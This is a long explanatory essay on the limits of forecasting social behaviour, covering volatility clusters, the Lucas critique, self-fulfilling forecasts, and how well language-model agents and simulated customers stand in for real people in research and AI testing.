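Because volatility comes in clusters, people can forecast part of a burst once it has begun. In the formula, the variance averages 1 in the long run, so a typical daily change is about 1 per cent. Suppose that the variance is 1 and the price falls by 5 per cent. Tomorrow's variance is 0.1 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.4, so a typical change is now 1.8 per cent. The extra variance then shrinks by a tenth a day on average, so it takes about a week to halve. A bank can use this forecast to hold more cash in reserve during the week after a crash. But the formula can't predict the crash itself, or whether prices will rise or fall afterwards.

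Moss similarly argues that a "50-year flood", one that happens every 50 years on average, doesn't have a reliable 2 per cent chance of happening this year, since there may be none for centuries and then several close together. The 2 per cent is a reasonable figure for a year picked at random, but an insurer covers a particular year. If floods cluster, the risk is higher than 2 per cent soon after a flood and lower in a long quiet period. Moss also suggests that ordinary statistical forecasts might work between bursts, when people mostly follow their routines, though he adds that nobody has proved this.

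### When the rules change

Social processes can change, unlike the urn's rule or the formula for variance. Moss and Edmonds write that natural scientists can assume that the processes they study are the same everywhere and always, whereas one could almost define social processes by their tendency to change fundamentally from time to time. A forecaster's model of a society may therefore be right at first and become wrong later.

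In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships economists find in past data depend on how people expected the government to behave. If the government changes its policy, people change their expectations and then their behaviour, so the old relationships no longer hold. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose a water company has appealed to the public every few years, always in a serious drought, to save water, and use fell by 10 per cent each time. An analyst might recommend an appeal every month. But people listened because appeals were rare and they could see that the reservoirs were low. After a few months, many would take no notice. The 10 per cent figure was accurate, and the analyst may have had plenty of data, but all of it came from the old policy.

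Lucas had in mind cases such as inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect prices to rise quickly, they build this into wages and prices, and the inflation no longer creates jobs. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. (Oil prices had a lot to do with that too, so the decade isn't a clean test.)

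Many economists responded by building models from people's preferences and the limits on what they can do, which should stay the same when policy changes. Moss and Edmonds object that nobody has shown that people have the preferences in these models, or that they all share one correct picture of the economy. An agent-based modeller can instead let agents change their rules when the policy changes. This works only as well as the modeller's evidence about how people change their rules, and data from before the policy change contain little such evidence. Someone modelling the water company's appeals could at least ask some households how they would respond to a monthly appeal, or try one in a single town.

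The critique matters more when more people notice the new policy and have a reason to respond. If the company moves its appeal from Monday to Tuesday, last year's 10 per cent is probably still a good forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also cause people to change their behaviour. In *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, Helbing lists this among the ways societies differ from most physical systems, since the observer takes part in the system and changes it.

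Suppose households would use 240 million litres of water on a hot day if they heard no forecast, but the reservoirs can safely supply only 180 million. When the water company forecasts demand above 180 million, households cut their use by half the excess. If the company forecasts 240 million, they save 30 million and use 210 million, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it.

The company can still make a forecast that comes true. If it announces 220, households save half of 40, which is 20, and use 220. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, the main one being that small changes in the forecast lead to small changes in behaviour. To find it, the company has to know how strongly people respond. It may still prefer the inaccurate forecast of 240, which saved more water. Judging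 its forecasters by their errors would then penalise them for a successful warning.

If people respond abruptly to a forecast, any forecast announced to them may turn out wrong. The economist Brian Arthur described a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60 of its 100 regulars turn up. If they all believe a forecast of fewer than 60, they all go, and if they all believe a forecast of 60 or more, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. A forecast kept secret could still be right, but the regulars couldn't use it to decide whether to go.

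Other forecasts come true because people believe them. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In a later version of the Music Lab, which *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* also describes, Salganik and Watts tested a mild form of this by giving songs false download counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so a large enough difference in quality can sometimes overcome a false forecast.

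### What remains predictable

Road traffic has most of these problems, but people can still predict a good deal about it. Drivers react to each other, and a small disturbance can turn flowing traffic into a jam. Helbing says nobody can forecast exactly when this will happen, even though it can make the difference between a stretch of motorway taking 2 minutes and taking 20. But researchers can predict which states the traffic can be in, under what conditions each can occur, how likely a breakdown is at a given flow, and roughly how long the journey takes in each state. A highway authority can use these predictions to decide how many cars to let on to the road, though a driver with a plane to catch can't use them to work out when to leave.

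Helbing also points out that interaction sometimes makes people *more* predictable. A driver surrounded by other cars has few choices, and social norms limit people in a similar way. Habits and short time horizons also make prediction easier. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections later. A vague question may be answerable even when a precise one isn't. For example, it is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when.

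AI systems have become fairly good at forecasting single events over the following weeks or months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, language models and people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Many of the questions concern politics, conflict or the economy. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

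In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. The models had already overtaken the general public. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants. One tournament involves a good deal of luck, but ForecastBench scores had been improving steadily with each generation of models. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap to the superforecasters has probably narrowed or closed.

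These systems usually read the news, look up how often similar things have happened, and estimate a probability, which is closer to what a human forecaster does than to simulating a society with an agent-based model. Their progress is evidence that some outcomes looked unpredictable only because nobody had the relevant knowledge or the time to collect it. A system that could read interviews with Lola's family might well have predicted her grades better than the best model in the Fragile Families Challenge. But the right forecast for whether a new Pólya urn will end up mostly red is 50 per cent, and a forecaster who gives it will score 0.25 however intelligent it is.

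## Whether agents run by language models make simulations more valid

Simulations can also use language-model agents, which are simulated people whose words and choices come from a large language model. In the models described so far, someone had to write every rule of behaviour, and a critic could point to what the rules left out. A language-model agent can respond to things the modeller never thought of, because the language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

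### How such a simulation runs

A modeller could replace the copying rule on the ten-household street with ten language-model agents. Each household gets a persona, a short description in plain English. For example, household 4 is a retired couple who are careful with money and friendly with household 5. The program also keeps a memory for each household, a written list of what it has seen, said and done. Every month the program selects the entries that seem most relevant, puts them into a prompt with the persona and the latest events, and asks the language model what the household does. It might answer that the couple ask household 5 about the new shower head and decide to wait for a sale.

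Another part of the program, the environment, works out the consequences. It adds the conversation to both households' memories and leaves household 4 without a shower head. It should also reject impossible actions. If household 4 says it has bought from a plumber at the door, the environment has to check whether the street has a plumber. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* points out that without such a check, agents may use resources that don't exist.

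*Generative Agents* (2023) popularized the use of language models to run simulated agents. Its 25 agents ran on ChatGPT and lived in a small simulated town, where they planned their days, remembered conversations and formed relationships. Later platforms have simulated more than 10,000 agents at once.

### Whether rich agents satisfy KIDS

A household like number 4 can haggle, change its mind or complain about the price of water, even if nobody programmed any prices. That seems to remove many of the simplifications that Edmonds and Moss objected to. But under KIDS, detail should come from evidence about the target, and "careful with money" isn't evidence about anyone on a real street. The language model fills in the rest from its training text, so the added detail may be true of retired couples or only of the way people write about them. The modeller can't trace a detail to its source, or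 remove it to see whether it mattered.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) concludes that simulations with language-model agents have neither the simplicity of a small formal model nor the empirical support of a data-driven one. Axelrod's argument for simple models doesn't support them, because nobody fully understands what goes on inside a language model.

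An agent can also become more lifelike without becoming more accurate. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave language models a real person's earlier online comments and asked them to predict the next one. They used small, 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral. Ministral's comments in Luxembourgish were initially about three times as long as the real ones. After further training on comments by 3,800 other users, the model wrote comments of about the right length, but their meaning was slightly further from that of the real comments.

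Schwager and colleagues also found that a person's past comments were a better guide than a written biography. So a modeller who wants to follow KIDS can put evidence about real people into the prompt, such as what they said in a long interview.

### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments, then repeated all three two weeks later. The researchers built an agent for each person by giving a language model the interview transcript and telling it to imitate that person.

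The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and its best-known result was 85 per cent. This was the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that it was not the share of answers the agents got right.

A version from November 2026 uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the accuracy directly. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

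| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among the participants | 59.3% |
| Agent given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The naive rule of predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 20.2 percentage points below people's own consistency in repeating their answers. Demographic facts such as age, race and politics close only about a twentieth of that gap, even with one of the best language models available. Interviews close half of it, and interviews and surveys together close two-thirds. These differences are harder to see in the normalised figure, because the naive rule would score 75 per cent on it.

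People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark for predictions of their answers, but predictions can be more accurate than people are consistent. Suppose someone gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another answer the rest of the time, more or less at random. Two of this person's answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who always names the usual answer will be right 80 per cent of the time.

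The interviews contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Edmonds and Moss would approve of this test, since the researchers started with all the evidence and then checked how much they needed.

The language model may matter less than the evidence about each person. Decision trees, an older machine-learning method, scored 72.6 per cent using people's demographics and their answers to other survey questions. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. A researcher asking a new question wouldn't have those answers, and the interview agents don't need them.

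Interviews didn't help with the games, in which people decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of agents given interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The agents tended to pick whatever earned the most, which people often don't do. Perhaps people's accounts of themselves are a better guide to their opinions than to what they do when money is at stake.

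### Predicting groups and experiments

Many researchers care less about individuals than about how a group would react. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable reading of the evidence. Its strongest example is a study in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, or 0.91 after adjusting for measurement error. The paper describes the adjusted result as predicting 91 per cent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83 per cent, which is still very good.

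In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the agents given interviews and surveys also ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but they typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. A researcher who used these agents to plan an experiment would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

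*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts how different groups' answers are distributed, using no interviews and a small model that can run on a laptop. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.1 per cent for an ordinary statistical model and 5.6 per cent when every group was given the national figures, so the improvement was small. The simulation was better than the statistical model at predicting the direction in which a group differs, with a score of 84.3 per cent against 76.8. On entirely new questions, two models running on a provider's servers had smaller errors than the laptop model, so better models seem to help.

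These results are good enough to support Anthis and colleagues' recommendation to use simulated people, for now, in pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility may be worse than raising a false alarm. But the agents in these studies answered without talking to one another, so we can't infer from these results whether a society of such agents would behave like a real one.

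### Believability as a test

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted. In 22 of them, the main evidence of validity was a judgement that the simulation seemed realistic, and 15 of those had no other evidence. The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers or, in some cases, another language model.

*Generative Agents* used this kind of test. A hundred people ranked how believable agents' answers were in interviews about their memories and plans. The full design ranked above versions with parts of the memory system removed, and above human workers asked to play the same characters. This was a fair way to test which design produced the best characters, but if agents can seem more believable than people, believability can't measure how closely they resemble people.

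Newer models make this problem worse. In a Turing test where judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* warns that a fluent justification makes it hard for people to notice that an agent's decision has no sound basis. If household 4 gives a touching reason for not buying a shower head, readers may forget to ask whether couples like this one buy them.

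Comparisons with human data are better, but only if they test what the simulation is meant to explain. Larooij and Törnberg describe simulations meant to show how a social media platform's algorithm affects its users. Researchers validated these simulations by checking whether the posts were written in a realistic style. A simulation could pass that check and still be wrong about who shares what with whom, which is what the algorithm would change.

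### From accurate individuals to accurate totals

Even agents that match real people closely can produce the wrong total. Suppose that the ten households can all see each other, and each buys a shower head once a certain number of others have one. The first household needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first household buys, which persuades the second, which persuades the third, until all ten have bought. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example about riots in 1978.)

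Suppose a simulation gets nine of the ten households right but makes the second one wait for two others instead of one. The first household buys and nobody follows. The simulation is 90 per cent accurate about individuals but predicts one shower head instead of ten. If the modeller instead mixes up the ten numbers so that every household has the wrong one, all ten still buy, and the simulation predicts the correct total.

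The example also shows why variety matters. The households wait for an average of 4.5 others to buy. If half the simulated households wait for four and half for five, the average is right, but nobody buys.

Language models tend to understate how much people differ. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that the models act like an "average persona" because training rewards common responses. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Each player receives what they ask for, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the language models tested almost always chose 19 or 20.

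Giving agents different personas doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, the spread of its agents' answers was 70 per cent of the real spread. Interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. The agents' opinions were also too closely correlated with their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the human participants, 0.57 among the demographic agents and 0.38 among the agents given interviews and surveys. A study of polarisation that used any of these agents would therefore start with a society that was too polarised.

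A newer model won't necessarily fix this. GPT-4o, the older model, showed little loss of variety in the demographic version of the same test. Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent and reduced most of the distortions further. The agents' choices in the games were still unrealistic.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies and found that 14 compared the agents' average behaviour with human data. Only nine looked at how much that behaviour varied, and most of those found too little variation.

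Interaction between agents can add further errors. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation of Reddit in which whether a comment's first vote was positive or negative influenced agents more than it influences people. In a market for songs, this stronger effect could let a song with an early lead beat a better one. Developers also train language models to be agreeable, so a group of agents may reach a consensus that the people they represent never would.

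### The same character in a different format

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much a result can depend on details that social scientists would consider unimportant. They had language-model agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the earlier tournament example. Every agent had the same character, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff. The only difference was whether the prompt described this character in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

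When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. Each version ran 30 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given the paragraph. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and refusing earns 5, so this is the largest difference possible. Agents given the paragraph must therefore have cooperated in almost every round, and agents given the table in almost none.

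The size of the gap in games between two agents depended on the model:

| Model | Shift in cooperation from changing the format |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

These four models were available at the same time and differed enormously, so researchers have to test the model their simulation uses. Stronger models released since then may be steadier. Differences between models may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with opponents who refused up to 30 per cent of the time, and another in which the agents never forgave a betrayal.

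Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game, however, had little effect. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI posted and replied on a social network. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five slightly increased the share of interactions between agents who agreed, from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. Changing the length of the agents' memory had no significant effect.

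People are sensitive to wording too. Ye and colleagues found that describing the game in moral terms made their agents more cooperative, and it may well do the same to people. But the format effect has no counterpart in real people, because their characters aren't written in a table.

An earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reports that most of the studies ran their simulation only once and that none did the sensitivity analysis needed. Wu and colleagues judged that 20 of their 21 studies did at least a partial sensitivity analysis. The two reviews chose their studies differently and probably set different standards.

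Cost is not always a good reason to avoid repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation with 100 agents that needs 100,000 calls to a language model. At OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025, each run would cost about $5, so running each of three formats 30 times would cost about $450. Stronger models and larger simulated societies cost much more.

### Results that the model has already read about

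Contamination occurs when a language model reproduces a result because its training data described that result. The training data almost certainly includes descriptions of Schelling's work on segregation. If agents in a simulated city separate into two groups, the language model may have recognised the situation and reproduced Schelling's result, and the modeller may wrongly conclude that the process emerged from the agents' choices.

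This undermines one of the most common checks, which is whether a simulation reproduces a well-known social pattern, such as people making friends with those like themselves. It was a main form of validation in 14 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. Reproducing such a pattern would be weak evidence for the validity of a model with hand-written rules, but with a language model, that evidence gets weaker the better known the pattern is.

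"Predictions" of past events have the same weakness. Removing names and dates from the prompt may not be enough, because, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model can often work out which event the prompt describes.

The best protection against contamination is to test the model on results it can't have seen. Hewitt and colleagues did this with experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, and the correlation was 0.90, no worse than for the published ones. Contamination therefore can't explain their main result. It also can't easily explain the success of the interview agents, because published tables of survey results don't show how each person answered.

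A modeller can also change the situation so that the famous result should no longer occur. Schelling found only slight segregation when there were equal numbers of each kind of resident and they wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them. If language-model agents with that preference still segregate sharply, the modeller should suspect that they are reproducing the famous result instead of acting on the preference.

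### Plausible agents and plausible mechanisms

Even if the agents are accurate, varied and uncontaminated, and the totals match, the simulation could still produce those totals in a way unrelated to how people do. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers as well as a person can, but most people don't multiply that way.

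Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a simulation can generate a pattern from whether its mechanism is plausible. To claim that the mechanism is plausible, a modeller has to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process, and give evidence for each match. Zhao and colleagues find that many studies skip this step and treat believable agents as evidence for claims about the whole society.

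Many mechanisms can fit the same data, as the Anasazi models showed, and language models make this old problem harder to solve. Gunaratne and Garibay could read each rule for choosing a field and compare it with another. But the rule that makes household 4 wait for a sale is spread across billions of numbers in the language model, and the reason the agent gives for its decision may not be what produced it.

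Zhao and colleagues argue that a model without a plausible mechanism can't be used to test what would happen under a new policy. This seems slightly too strong, because GPT-4 predicted the effects of many experimental treatments even though nobody knows how closely its workings resemble a person's thinking. Researchers were able to check those predictions against the results of real experiments, but they can't do that for a policy nobody has tried. If such a policy also differs a lot from earlier ones, only knowledge of the mechanism can give a reason to expect the simulation to stay accurate.

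### Where researchers draw the line

Most proposals for limiting the use of these simulations agree on the easy cases. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* most readily accepts language-model agents in games and workshops, where an agent only has to be a good conversation partner. It also accepts them for exploring ideas, provided that the results hold up with different random seeds, wordings and models. It would allow them for explaining causes only as limited parts of a conventional simulation with explicit rules, and it rejects precise numerical forecasts. Wu and colleagues would let researchers draw conclusions about general patterns in a group when the average behaviour is right but the variety is too low, but they advise against relying on exact proportions or the story of any one agent.

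The results of Hewitt and colleagues are evidence against a blanket ban on numerical forecasts. A ban makes more sense for simulations in which agents interact, since nobody has shown comparable accuracy for a whole simulated society. Better accuracy may still not be enough for some research. According to *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, researchers increasingly agree that language models may never replace people in studies meant to discover something new about human behaviour. A surprising result from a model would still have to be checked with people before anyone could know it was true of them.

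*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) stays within these limits. It simulates the market for AI systems and the benchmarks that rank them. Fixed rules decide how 51 groups of customers choose products, while a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in one run) plays the companies, funders and regulator. The researchers can also replace the language model with simple rules and compare the results. They found that keeping a benchmark's questions secret usually brought its scores closer to customers' satisfaction, but sometimes moved them further away. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

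### An audit, step by step

Ye and colleagues propose a five-step "audit card". Suppose a researcher wants to claim that strategic agents learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

1. The researcher writes down the claim exactly, including whether it concerns GPT-5.2 or language-model agents in general.
2. The researcher lists the choices that could affect the result and marks those that mean something in the target. The number of rounds does, but the use of bullet points doesn't.
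3. Before running anything, the researcher records which variations to try and what result would still count as support for the claim.
4. The researcher runs them all and reports how much each one changed the outcome.
5. The researcher then classifies the claim as robust, limited in scope, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive.

With GPT-5.2, cooperation disappears when the paragraph becomes a list, so the claim depends on the implementation and the researcher should drop it. If cooperation disappeared only in short games, the researcher could keep the claim but limit it to long ones. Nobody can vary everything, so Ye and colleagues advise starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim, trying several versions of each, and using several companies' models before making claims about language models in general. A claim about policy needs a more thorough audit than a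 suggestion for further research.

Passing the audit shows that a result is stable, but not that it is true of people. DeepSeek's agents hardly reacted to the format, but they could still be much more or less cooperative than human players. Larooij and Törnberg's minimum standard therefore requires both repeated runs and human evidence about the specific behaviour the simulation is meant to explain.

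*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* adds a test of whether conversations between agents affect a simulation's results. In the street example, the modeller would record how often the language-model households buy a shower head, then replace them with households that buy equally often but ignore each other. If both versions produce the same totals, the talk between neighbours does not help explain them, however natural it sounds. If the totals differ, talk matters in the simulation, but the modeller still has to ask the real neighbours whether they discuss their showers.

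## Simulated users as tests of AI systems

Developers of customer-service AI often test it with a simulated user, a language-model agent that plays the customer. Each conversation has only one customer, so researchers can check this simulation in a way that nobody can check a simulated society. They can replace the simulated user with a person, keep everything else the same, and see whether the customer-service AI does equally well.

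### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. In its 165 tasks, an AI agent works for an online shop or an airline. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools to read and change a database of customers and orders. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer from a short script that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. In the script, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct result. The agent passes only if the sole change is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right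 credit card, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This automatic marking is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if each task has only one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the scripts until nothing in them was ambiguous, but real customers are often unsure what they want. An agent can also pass while breaking the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

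Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated customer may reason badly or forget things, and suggest that this is realistic because real customers do too. But these mistakes are realistic only if real customers make the same ones about as often.

### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then gave the same role to 31 language models and scored each one on a likeness index from 0 to 100.

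The index is the average of six scores. Four compare how customers behave: their style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares the ratings that customers give the agent afterwards. Zhou and colleagues score a behaviour by taking its rate among simulated customers and its rate among people, doubling the smaller, dividing by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

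The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of participants, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were generally too cooperative and gave too much information at once. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation in another task, the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. These examples are clearer than the score for reacting to errors, which counts emotional or accusing words in all of a customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent.

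Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Among OpenAI's models, newer ones tended to score higher, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Telling a model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of its messages containing a dash also rose from 59 to 73 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for people.

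The index gives all six scores equal weight, but a developer may need only one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31 models, 60.3. Yet when it simulated the user, the agent's success rates matched those with real people as closely as the rates with one group of people matched those with another. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might reasonably choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet over DeepSeek-V3.1.

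### Calibration error

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the simulated user. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore make its agent appear about nine percentage points better by changing only the model that plays the customer.

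They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of these tasks. To choose the 18, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by how many runs the agent passed (zero to five), and took three from each of the six groups.

Their calibration error measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated users is from its success rate with people at the same level of difficulty:

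error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the level's share of the human conversations. An invented example has three levels:

| Tasks | Share of human conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 40% | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 3 |
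| Easy | 40% | 80% | 70% | 10 | 4 |

The error is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 percentage points. The weighted averages are almost the same, 53 per cent with simulated users and 52 with people, because the simulation underestimates performance on the hard tasks and overestimates it on the others. The formula counts every gap as positive, so they can't cancel out.

Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 15.1 points across all US participants. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The agent also succeeded in fewer conversations with AAVE speakers, 39.4 per cent compared with 50.6 per cent for Standard American English speakers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. However, all the AAVE speakers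 were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

### Regression to the mean

The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks inflates the calibration error. Suppose the agent passes a task one time in five. It has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five trial runs (0.8⁵), which would put the task in the level marked 0 per cent. If the same simulated user tried all the tasks at that level again, the agent would probably pass some of them, just as it would probably fail some of the tasks it had passed five times out of five. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for their extreme results usually give less extreme results the next time.

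Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, so part of the gap would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user.

How large a part depends on how the true success rates are spread across tasks. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, the calculation is the same as for Pólya's urn, and a task with *k* passes in five runs has an expected success rate of (*k* + 1)/7. That is 14 per cent for the tasks marked 0 and 86 per cent for those marked 100. The average gap across the six levels would be 8.6 points. With only three tasks per level, chance differences between tasks would raise the expected error to about 11, nearly as much as Seshadri and colleagues found for speakers of Standard American English. (It would be smaller if the agent almost always passed or almost always failed most tasks.)

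The same assumption casts doubt on another of their results. When they told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but about 11 should move when rerun even with the same prompt.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of the error. It would predict a success rate of about 57 per cent for the tasks marked 60, but US participants succeeded in only 39.0 per cent of conversations about them. It also can't explain why the error was larger for one dialect than for the other, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

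Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and using fresh runs for the comparison solves this problem. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by sorting tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, which makes luck in a few runs matter much less. They also measured an error of 8.1 points between one group of people and another. A simulated user with an error of 8 points could therefore be as good a stand-in as another group of participants.

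### Whether simulation flatters the agent

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate was 63.6 per cent with people as customers. It was higher, at up to 77.8 per cent, when most of the general-purpose language models were used to simulate the customers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode".

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with US participants and an average of 50.0 per cent with simulated users on the same 18 tasks, a gap of about 5 points. The study's higher figures for simulated users, between 67.0 and 75.9 per cent, are not comparable with the human figure because they cover all 115 shop tasks, and the 18 were chosen to include many hard ones. The simulation did not overstate the agent's success with speakers of Standard American English, which was 50.6 per cent, but it overstated success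 with speakers of African American Vernacular English by more than 10 points.

The studies used different agents and simulated users, and Zhou and colleagues included airline tasks. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge how well each participant had played the role, and kept only the conversations that passed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62 per cent of the failures to the customer alone. A filter like Zhou and colleagues' would probably have removed some of those conversations and raised the human success rate. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how much simulated users overstate an agent's success with customers who don't read the instructions.

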